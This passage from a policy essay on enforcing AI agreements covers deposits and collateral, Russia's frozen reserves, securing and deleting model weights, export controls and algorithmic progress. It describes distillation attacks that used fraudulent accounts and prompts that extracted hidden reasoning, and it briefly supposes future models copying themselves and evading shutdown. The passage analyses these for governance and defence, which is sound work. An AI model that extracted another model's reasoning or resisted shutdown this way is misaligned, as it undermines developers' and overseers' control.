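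In their model, an entrepreneur borrows money to buy machines and runs them. She can walk away at any time. If she does, the lender gets the machines, but not her skill or the savings in her private account. Let *R* be what the project would still earn with her, and *L* what the machines would earn in their best use without her. *R* is larger, so both she and the lender can gain from a new deal.

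The outcome depends on how they bargain. Hart and Moore assume that the entrepreneur first makes an offer, which the lender can accept or reject. If the lender rejects it, he can put the machines to their other use for good, or wait for another offer. Each side is equally likely to make that second offer. If it fails too, the machines stand idle for a period and the bargaining starts again. Under these rules, the lender's claim is worth

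max(*L*, *R*/2)

or whichever is larger, the value of the machines without the entrepreneur or half of what the project would still earn with her. She won't pay more than this in total, whatever the contract requires, because she could do better by walking away and bargaining.

In one of Hart and Moore's examples, a project earns 10 a year for three years, and the interest rate is zero. The machines alone would earn 4 a year. At the start, *R* is 30 and *L* is 12, so the lender can count on 15, perhaps as three payments of 5. If the contract required 6 a year, or 18 in total, the entrepreneur would walk away and bargain the debt down to 15. But if the machines alone could earn 6 a year, *L* would be 18, and she would pay the full 18 because the lender could get that much without her.

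This limit can prevent a good project from starting. Suppose the machines cost 20 and could earn 4 a year without her. The project would make a profit of 10, but nobody would lend her more than 15. If she had less than 5 of her own, she could not go ahead.

The lender's claim also shrinks as the project gets older. After the first year, *R* is 20 and *L* is 8, so the claim is worth 10, half of *R*. A year later it is worth 5. The one-half comes from assuming that both sides are equally likely to make the second offer. A lender with less bargaining power might get a smaller share of *R*, but he could always take *L* instead.

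### A developer that keeps its staff and weights

Hart and Moore wrote about loans, so applying their work to AI agreements is an inference. Suppose a developer has promised to limit its training, put a deposit in escrow, and placed its chips in a building that an outside party controls. If it breaks the promise, it loses the deposit and the chips. It keeps its staff and any copies of its weights stored elsewhere, because no creditor can seize them.

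The developer would therefore lose the deposit, plus the cost and delay of replacing its chips, but not the full value of the company. Losing the chips hardly matters if it can rent equally good ones the next day, but could stop its research for years if advanced chips are scarce or other suppliers refuse to deal with it. The security that chips provide depends on the rest of the market, and will usually decline as newer chips come out.

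A deposit can offset some of this decline. Hart and Moore's lender can't touch the entrepreneur's savings, but an escrow would let the lender take part of them. If she placed 5 in escrow at the start of the example, she could credibly promise 20 instead of 15, because she would also lose the deposit if she walked away. To deter a breach, a deposit would have to exceed the developer's expected gain divided by the chance of getting caught.

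Bargaining could weaken the threat. The seized chips are probably worth more with the developer's staff than without them, so after a breach both sides might prefer that the developer pay a fee and get its chips back. A developer that expects such a deal has less to fear from breaking its promise. Holding a deposit in an unalterable program avoids part of this problem, because nobody can change the program to return the deposit once it is forfeited. But whoever received the money could still give it back, unless the program destroyed it instead of paying it out.

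A lender who is paid late with interest ends up about as well off as one paid on time, but taking a developer's deposit after it trains a forbidden model does not remove the model. If the model is what Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous, the deposit can only work as a deterrent. Deposits are better suited to promises that do limited harm when broken, such as promises to report where chips are or to admit inspectors on time.

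### When the debtor is a state

States can keep even more from their creditors. A foreign court can't send bailiffs to a government's power stations or data centres, and the government's own courts are unlikely to help. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued that a country's wish to keep a good reputation for repayment is not enough to support lending, so loans to small countries must rest on direct sanctions, such as interference with their trade.

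The usual argument for reputation is that a country repays so that it can borrow again in bad years. Bulow and Rogoff reply that a country with large debts could stop paying, invest the money abroad, and draw on those investments in bad years instead of borrowing. This assumes that the country can keep its investments safe from its creditors. If the creditors can freeze those investments, they have a direct sanction.

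However, Bulow and Rogoff find in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* that the ability to threaten harsher penalties may not help lenders at all. They treat repayment as a continuing negotiation in which heavily indebted countries get their debts reduced. A lender that blocks a country's trade earns nothing while the blockade lasts, so both sides have reason to settle before it begins. Hart and Moore, comparing the two models, point out that no blockade happens in Bulow and Rogoff's equilibrium.

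By the same reasoning, a deposit or a freeze can secure an agreement between states only up to the value of the assets each state has left within the other's reach, and a government can often change that amount. The freeze on Russia's central bank reserves is the largest test so far.

### Russia's frozen reserves

In late February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. It held €204 billion of Russian assets under sanctions at the end of September 2026, according to *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026), from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

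The freeze immediately stopped Russia from using the money to support its currency, which fell sharply. Its central bank raised interest rates to 20%, and the government restricted moving money abroad. In June 2022 Russia missed payments on its foreign debt, although it had the money and wanted to pay, because sanctions had closed the usual payment channels.

But the rouble recovered within about two months, helped by the restrictions and by high oil and gas prices. Russia could still use the gold in its own vaults and its reserves in Chinese yuan, as one would expect from Bulow and Rogoff's reasoning. It was also still fighting the war at the end of 2025, almost four years after the freeze.

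This is only weak evidence against using foreign assets as security, because a threat can't deter a country that doesn't foresee it. The governments acted after the invasion, and Russia apparently had not expected them to go so far. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody had predicted the seizure of the reserves. A clear warning might have had more effect, or it might have led Russia to move more of its money home before invading.

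The legal position is still unsettled. Until December 2025, EU governments had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so a single country could have ended it. They then made it indefinite but failed to agree on using the reserves to back a large loan to Ukraine, mainly because Belgium feared it might have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the plan. They decided instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the EU's own credit.

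In August 2026, EU foreign ministers again raised the possibility of seizing Russian assets. Blackburn (2026), in *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*, reports that the ministers accepted in their letter that no member state should bear undue financial risk. In an opinion piece, *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, Firestone (2026) argues that the only legal way to take Russia's own money is to transfer it towards the reparations Russia owes Ukraine. He distinguishes this money from the cash the sanctions have generated, which he says does not belong to Russia.

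The EU has been taking part of that income since 2024. As Russia's bonds mature, the repayments accumulate at Euroclear, which invests them. In October 2026 Euroclear reported earnings of €3.6 billion on the frozen assets, 6% less than a year earlier, according to *Euroclear получил 3,6 млрд евро от замороженных российских активов* (2026), from the Russian channel Moskva 24. After more than four years of war, European governments still had not taken the original sum.

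Russia has responded through its own courts. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear sued the Russian central bank in Belgium to block the ruling (The Moscow Times, *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court*, 2026). In September 2026 the central bank challenged the EU regulation that stops it from recovering its money, according to the state outlet Sputnik (*Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear*, 2026). Each side's courts have little power over assets outside their own territory, so the Moscow judgment can hurt Euroclear in Russia, where it and its clients have assets, but does not release the money frozen in Brussels.

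An escrow would have avoided some of these disputes, because Russia and the West would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a breach and who received the money. It would also have stopped Russia from withdrawing the deposit early. Governments that fear a freeze can bring ordinary reserves home first, much as customers moved away from Microsoft, and Russia had already sold most of its American government bonds in 2018. But a state has to consent to an escrow, and a state that already plans to break the agreement has a strong reason to keep its deposit small.

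## Can weights, algorithms and expertise be withheld?

A developer that forfeits its deposit and its chips still has its weights, its training methods and its staff. All three hold knowledge that can spread, each in a different way. Weights can leak as a file, and outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. Methods spread through papers and conversations, and employees take their skills with them when they change jobs. Machines can do a fair amount to keep unpublished weights from leaking, but much less to stop the rest from spreading.

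### Guarding weights before release

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, they stay on servers the developer controls, and customers can use the model only through an interface. The size of the file also gives some protection against theft. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the size of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, as about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. If the servers could send out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need 65 days to copy the larger version and 16 days for the smaller one. That would give the developer time to notice, although an employee with a portable drive might need only an afternoon.

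Sharing the file with a few trusted people is risky too. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop weights from spreading after such limited sharing, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

Encryption could make the copies useless. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a scheme called "controlled deployment", in which a model runs only on approved chips, each sealed in with a guarantee processor. It would work roughly like this:

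1. The developer trains the model on sealed chips.
2. Before the weights leave a chip's enclosure, the guarantee processor encrypts them so that only certain other guarantee processors can decrypt them.
3. The owner can store the encrypted file or send it anywhere, but an ordinary computer can't run it.
4. An approved chip decrypts the weights inside its own enclosure and runs the model only with the required safeguards, such as filters against misuse.
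5. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the secret keys.

Aarne and Petrie describe the result as "a kind of logical wall" around the approved chips. Anyone could still copy the file, but using it would require a key that never leaves the hardware. A state that leads in AI could install its model on a rival's sealed chips. The rival could use the model in private for as long as it liked, but could not change it, remove its safeguards or pass it on. The leading state might give up less this way than by handing over the weights.

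However, one broken chip could be enough to let the weights out. A secret training run at the frontier takes thousands of unlocked chips, whereas Aarne and Petrie accept that extracting a finished model may require compromising only one device. They suggest that inspectors test about one in every thousand new devices. If an attacker has slipped *n* compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one is

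1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is 63% for a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and 0.1% for a single device, so the test is much better at protecting limits on training than at keeping a model secret.

The scheme also covers only models that developers train on sealed chips. If the developer alone sets the rules, it can change them and publish the weights whenever it wants. To restrain the developer, other parties would need a say over the rules, and the chips would have to resist tampering by the developer's own engineers.

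Weaker protections are closer to being ready for use. Some of Nvidia's chips can already encrypt the data they handle. In January 2025 the American government issued an export rule that would have made some foreign data centres keep weights behind a "narrow, well-defined API", an interface that returns a model's answers but not its weights. Petrie and colleagues note that the rule was meant to stop even rogue employees with physical access. The government withdrew the rule that May.

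### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Suppose a developer has trained a forbidden model and agrees to delete it. Inspectors can verify that a known device no longer holds the weights by sending it enough random numbers to fill its entire memory, then checking that it can return them all. It can do so only if it has overwritten everything else. But inspectors can't run this test on a drive they don't know about.

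Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run wouldn't rule out copying. Barnett points out that somebody might still recover the weights through a *side channel*, such as tiny changes in a chip's power use while it computes. The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief, because it has the machines. Surveillance that begins after the model is discovered may also be too late, since somebody may already have moved a copy elsewhere.

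Sealed chips might partly solve the problem. If every copy of the weights had always been encrypted, and inspectors knew which chips held the keys, destroying those keys would leave only useless files. But the developer would have to use sealed chips from the first day of training, and the inspectors would have to be confident that nobody had ever broken into one. The method can't help with a model that already exists on ordinary machines.

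An agreement can therefore treat the deletion of a dangerous model only as a promise. After a deletion, Barnett would still want outsiders to watch the developer for signs that weights were being moved elsewhere. This monitoring would have no obvious end date.

### After release: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its website and interface on 23 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it promised to release the full weights by 4 November, and it published them that day. Until then, Moonshot could have cut off any user or withdrawn the model completely. It can still close accounts on its own service, but it can do nothing about copies on other people's computers. Its public download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the few lines of code needed to fetch and run the model.

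The model trails the best closed models overall but comes close on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model is also easy to copy, since a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download 1.4 terabytes in about three hours and the file would fit on a portable drive. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists Kimi K3, the model K3.1 Pro builds on, at 1.56 terabytes. A few months earlier, Barnett put the top open models at about one terabyte.

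Running the model is harder than downloading it. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model's 1.4 terabytes takes 18 of them, slightly more than the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues proposed for unmonitored clusters. The limit is a weak barrier because it is based on computing speed, and newer chips have much more memory. Six of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, could hold the model and would have roughly the speed of 16 H100s.

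Patient users may not need AI chips. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time. If each parameter is stored in 4 bits, the computer has to read 52 gigabytes from memory for every *token*, the short piece of text that a model writes in one step. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory, reading 400 gigabytes a second, could write up to about eight tokens a second. That is too slow for a business with many customers but fast enough for one malicious user. Users with more money needn't depend on American chips either, because Huawei has announced support for the model on its own systems.

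Moonshot tried to withhold cybersecurity expertise from Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on the subject from part of the training data and from the exercises it used for later training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, this reduced the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting security flaws from 90.5% to 81.0%. The previous model had scored 33%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

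This result is discouraging for Luuk's proposal to keep dangerous knowledge out of training data. The model seems to have gained most of its hacking ability from general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Anyone with enough chips can also train the model on the missing material. Removing data may work better for biology, where a model can't infer as much from general skill, but Moonshot's test didn't measure that.

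Future models might be even harder to recall if they could rent computers, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses extreme countermeasures against such a model, including shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disrupt electronics. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

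### Abilities that leave through the answers

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, others can copy some of the model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They send the teacher many questions, save the answers, and adjust the student's weights until it gives similar ones. The student usually learns more if it is also trained on the teacher's *reasoning*, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Another method is to have the teacher grade the student's attempts and reward the student for good marks.

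Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and this can work well. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model in two ways. It solved 47% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, after learning by trial and error, and 72.6% after learning from about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the much larger R1.

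*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 questions, with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised a similar model's score on the same competition from about 27% to 50%. At half the chips' theoretical speed, that is about 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for reporting a training run in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Distillation can improve a good model cheaply, but it can't make one from nothing. Both students had already learned a great deal from earlier training, which somebody had paid for.

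Companies also distil their rivals' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese developers together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording politically sensitive replies to suit censors |
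| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using software tools; programming; data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming; coordinating several tools |

These figures average about 700 exchanges per account, which is normal for a busy customer. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for the same narrow requests across many accounts. Closing accounts had little effect, because the developers bought access from resellers who replaced each closed account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

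Anthropic competes with these developers and favours export controls, so it had an interest in publishing this. American agencies have since made broader accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies, including Alibaba, and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". Counts of exchanges show that the companies collected a lot of data, but not how much it improved their models. To measure that, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the data, as DeepSeek did with its own.

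In September 2026 OpenAI reported another campaign, which began in early July and targeted the reasoning that the company hides from its users. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated their conversations with the models to draw out the hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

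OpenAI then improved its defences. In its internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, 2026). New attacks may do better than the ones OpenAI tried. The defences also protect only the reasoning, and a student can still learn from the answers, which OpenAI has to hand over because customers pay for them.

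Some of the answers used in distillation come from people who obtained them honestly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but that preventing a developer from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder. The teacher model's owner cannot recall a conversation that a user has saved, whatever it does to the user's account.

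Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The argument is convincing in the case of a company that wants to match the frontier in every field, which has to train a very large student model on a very large number of answers. It is less convincing in the case of somebody who wants one ability, as the 26-minute training run shows. Identity checks and limits on each customer's use can slow distillation and make it more expensive, but stopping it completely would probably require the developer to sell to very few people or to nobody.

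### Keeping algorithms secret

An algorithm can be much smaller than a set of weights. A few pages may describe it fully, and a researcher can remember the main idea. Governments and companies have relied on secrecy, limits on publication and export law to withhold algorithms, because people can take one without smuggling out a file and there is no customer account to close.

Secrecy is the simplest way to withhold knowledge, because the developer needs nobody's permission and already wants to keep its advantage. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model, R1. American agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled American models while developing R1, so it may not have rediscovered everything by itself. But competitors learned from o1's release that long reasoning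 was worth pursuing, and OpenAI could not sell the product without revealing that.

A limit on publication has to bind even people who would prefer to publish. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission. This kept the details secret, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. AI researchers have no comparable agreement. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups still publish efficient ways of training models across scattered machines, one of the developments he thinks could defeat controls on chips.

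Export law can punish people who take a method or a model abroad. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models overseas, but not using them from abroad through a website, an app or an interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

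These exemptions closely track who holds the weights. A foreign customer who uses a model through an interface never holds them, so the Chinese company can still cut that customer off. The company loses this power if it installs the model abroad, which the draft would require permission to do. Requiring a licence for something already public would mostly burden law-abiding companies, because everyone else could download it. The withdrawn American rule of 2025 likewise covered the weights of some closed models but left out published ones.

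The draft could still matter a great deal for unpublished models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out less than three weeks after the ministry announced the draft, and would now appear to count as public. For a successor, officials might be able to refuse before the weights go online, but they would have only one chance with each model because refusing after release has no effect. The law would also depend on the company obeying it, since nothing in the draft physically prevents an upload.

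### Skills that people can lose

Published knowledge may not be enough to build something difficult. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon also depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. The designers they interviewed at the American weapons laboratories used computer programs that only approximated an explosion, and had learned from years of tests which results to trust. New designers picked up this judgement by working beside experienced ones.

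MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew on history as evidence that written information is not enough. If it were, later countries should have built their first bombs much faster than the United States did. The Soviet Union had detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb from spies, but still needed four years after Stalin ordered a full-scale effort in August 1945. Britain, whose scientists had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. Los Alamos had taken a little over two years from its opening to the first test.

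MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, the skill could die out with the people who had it. The world could "uninvent" the bomb in the limited sense that a later generation would know the physics but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

The United States later lost part of this skill by accident. In the 2000s it needed more of a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make Fogbank and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Engineers eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity that its first makers didn't know was important. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the work by about a year.

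That delay also weakens the argument, because a determined government recovered the skill fairly quickly. Knowing that something is possible, and having an old example to examine, makes reinvention much easier than invention. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment didn't test the practical skills needed to make one. South Africa, however, built six simple bombs without a full nuclear test.

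Other factors could explain why the British and Soviet programmes were slow. Both countries had to produce plutonium, which takes reactors and chemical plants, and Britain was short of money after the war. It is hard to separate the time they spent learning from the time spent building. A lack of tacit knowledge probably slows newcomers down, especially when they want an advanced weapon, but shortages of material seem to have been at least as important.

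In AI, tacit knowledge is probably easier to replace. Code specifies a method more exactly than a description of how to shape metal, and a researcher can try out an idea on a few chips in an afternoon. But nobody can practise training a frontier model on 16 chips, because the work involves thousands of chips that fail in unexpected ways and choices that may take weeks to prove wrong. If an agreement stopped large training runs for many years, the skill might fade much as MacKenzie and Spinardi described. The ban would have to hold everywhere, though, since a single secret programme could preserve the skill.

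### Holding on to experts

Some knowledge can be withheld. People who know how to do something can keep it to themselves, and governments and companies have several ways to influence whether they do.

Paying experts is the gentlest way to keep their expertise from spreading. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others funded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave tens of thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. AI researchers would cost much more. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than $100 million.

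Laws can enforce secrecy agreements, delay an employee's move to a competitor or restrict travel. Some states go further. In October 1946 the Soviet Union forcibly moved more than 2,000 German specialists and their families by train, and put the specialists to work in its weapons and aircraft industries. Such coercion can move experts across a border and keep them there, but reluctant experts can still work slowly or hide ideas.

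These methods all work through the expert's own choices, even when the choices are very bad. No device can cut off a skill in somebody's head the way a prepaid meter cuts off a household's power, whatever the household wants. Barnett expects that researchers might move to countries that refuse to track them. He also sees an advantage in how few people can advance the frontier, since a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme unnoticed.

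### When the expert is a model

If AI companies succeed in automating their own research, skills that used to take a person years to learn will be stored in a model's weights. Anyone who copied the weights would get this tacit knowledge without hiring or training anyone. A secret programme would no longer need to recruit famous researchers, which would remove one of the best ways of detecting it.

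An automated expert, unlike a human one, needs chips and electricity to work, so a lock on chips could stop it. A developer that keeps the weights behind an interface can also cut off a million automated researchers by closing their accounts.

How much a lock on large clusters would slow automated research depends on how many copies of the AI the research needs. If one copy occupies 20 chips, a cluster of 20,000 can run 1,000 copies, and each may work on many problems at once. A hidden cluster near the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could run perhaps one copy. The lock would therefore slow the research a great deal without ending it. The copies also need chips for their experiments, and a method that works well on a small model may fail on a large one. But even a single copy could work day and night to find methods that need fewer chips.

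Automation could also make human researchers easier to replace and later harder to bring back. If AI systems did most of the research for ten years, few people would still get the practice that builds tacit knowledge. A company or country in that position would lose much of its expertise whenever someone cut off its compute, whereas a laboratory of trained people would keep theirs. A state that relied on another country's models would be especially exposed, so it would have a strong reason to keep some of its own researchers in practice.

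## How quickly better algorithms make up for withheld compute

A developer that loses most of its chips can still get more out of the rest by improving its own training methods or adopting other people's. A lock on compute therefore weakens every year even if nobody breaks it. The rate depends mostly on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

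### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

*E* = *C* × *A*

*C* is the number of operations in a training run. *A* is how much each operation achieves compared with one using the methods of some starting year. If developers need only a third as many operations as a year ago to train an equally good model, *A* has tripled, and a run of 10²⁴ operations now achieves as much as a run of 3 × 10²⁴ did then.

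Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes *C* operations with today's methods, and that a lock holds a developer to *C*/*R*. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, the developer's effective compute after *t* years is (*C*/*R*) × *gᵗ*. The developer can train the model once this reaches *C*, which happens when *gᵗ* equals *R*. Taking logarithms gives the time for which the lock holds:

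*T* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, leaves training runs below 10²² operations unrestricted and bans runs above 10²⁴, so *R* is 100. The table gives *T* in years for this and two other values of *R*.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | *R* = 10 | *R* = 100 | *R* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

If *g* is 3, someone who stayed below the treaty's reporting limit could after 4.2 years train a model that would have required a banned run on the day of signing. If *g* is 60, this takes 13 months. A stricter lock helps less than one might expect, because each tenfold cut in compute adds the same delay. At *g* = 3, cutting a developer from 10,000 chips to 1,000 adds about two years, and cutting it further to 100 adds another two.

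A developer can make up for withheld compute sooner if the lock limits its budget rather than the number of operations it can run, because chips improve too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplied by a *g* of 3, that gives a combined gain of 3.9-fold a year, which offsets a hundredfold cut in 3.4 years. Training spread over many small sites would also weaken a lock, because it would lower *R* by letting a developer combine chips that the lock was meant to keep apart.

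Delay weakens a compute limit for the same reason. If a chip lock takes four years to spread and *g* = 3, methods will be 81 times as efficient by then, and a limit chosen today would be far too high by the time it took effect.

### Fixed limits and relative limits

The formula applies to a lock meant to keep a fixed ability out of reach. Such a lock eventually stops working unless somebody keeps lowering the compute limit. At *g* = 10, the treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall below two after one year.

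A lock meant to keep a rival behind can last much longer, because the leader uses the better algorithms too. If the leader has *R* times as much compute and both sides use the same methods, the leader also has *R* times as much effective compute, however much the methods improve. Aarne and Petrie have this kind of lock in mind when they tolerate small amounts of unregistered compute.

The rival still reaches the leader's present level eventually. If the training compute of both sides grows *k*-fold a year, the rival's delay is

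*L* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g* × *k*)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives *k* as about 5 for the models that use the most compute. For *R*, one could use the ratio of US to Chinese AI compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7. The delay is then about nine months at *g* = 3, six months at *g* = 10 and four months at *g* = 60. The ratio holds indefinitely, but the lead it gives is short and shrinks as progress speeds up. Aarne and Petrie want leaders to use their lead to defend against weaker models, and four months may not be enough for that.

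A lock that froze the rival's chips at their present number would work better. The leader's compute would keep growing, so after one year at *k* = 5 the ratio would be 35 instead of 7. But the leader would have to keep training larger models, which is what Barnett wants to prevent. If an agreement stops the leader as well, its lead no longer grows, and the lock has to keep the rival from reaching a fixed level of ability.

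A relative lock can also fail if the rival has better methods than the leader. Magic is an American company with far fewer chips than the largest developers. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $500,000 and took on the order of 10²³ operations, a tenth of the amount the draft treaty would ban. A model from a run ten times as large, which cost about $4 million, then predicted text better than any other open model of its kind. Magic calculates that the same result would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's methods.

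At *g* = 3, a fiftyfold advantage is worth more than three and a half years of ordinary progress and would easily outweigh a sevenfold disadvantage in chips. The comparison covers only open-weight models, and the leading closed developers may have methods as good as Magic's. It still shows how much better one developer's methods can be than another's at the same time. If a recipe like Magic's leaked, a lock designed to last several years could fail within weeks.

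### Why the estimates differ so much

The low end of Barnett's range comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 published results from language models released between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well each model predicted standard texts. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Their margin of error, from 5 to 14 months, puts *g* between 1.8 and 5.3.

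*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 by Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues measured a different quantity, the fall in the price of using open models after subtracting the fall in hardware prices. The three numbers are therefore close partly by coincidence, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

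The 60 comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of *catch-up* progress, which is how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls once some model has reached it. Later developers have an advantage over the first because they know the ability is possible, may have read how to achieve it, and can distil the earlier model. Measuring how well a model predicts standard texts also misses much of what makes a recent model useful, such as following instructions or reasoning through a problem.

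A developer under a lock is usually trying to catch up with models others have already trained, so the higher estimates are more relevant. If every country stopped before anyone had trained a dangerous model, a developer would have nothing to catch up with or distil, and the lower estimates would be more appropriate. This is another argument for Barnett's view that governments have to act early.

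*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how uncertain even a careful estimate is. It puts models that took different tests on a single scale of ability, and treats a model's score as

score = *k′* × ln(*C*) + *b*

where *C* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the model's algorithms. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The central value of *k′*, the benefit of extra compute, was 0.168. Dividing the first by the second gives the yearly gain in logarithms, so *g* is *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

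Since *k′* is inside an exponent, a small mistake in it has a large effect. Halving *k′* would raise *g* to 34, and doubling it would lower *g* to 2.4. Three families of models gave results from 1 to 50. The estimate rises to about 9, with a range of 3 to 40, when it tracks the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, which may be ahead because they used more compute.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

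That is lower than any figure in Barnett's range, but it applies to small models, easy tests and published material. A study that counted only recipes would find a much lower *g* than one that also counted data. When compute is withheld, both matter, because a developer short of chips can download a better collection of text as easily as it can read a paper. Private data is an exception because its owner can guard the files.

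### The newest measurements

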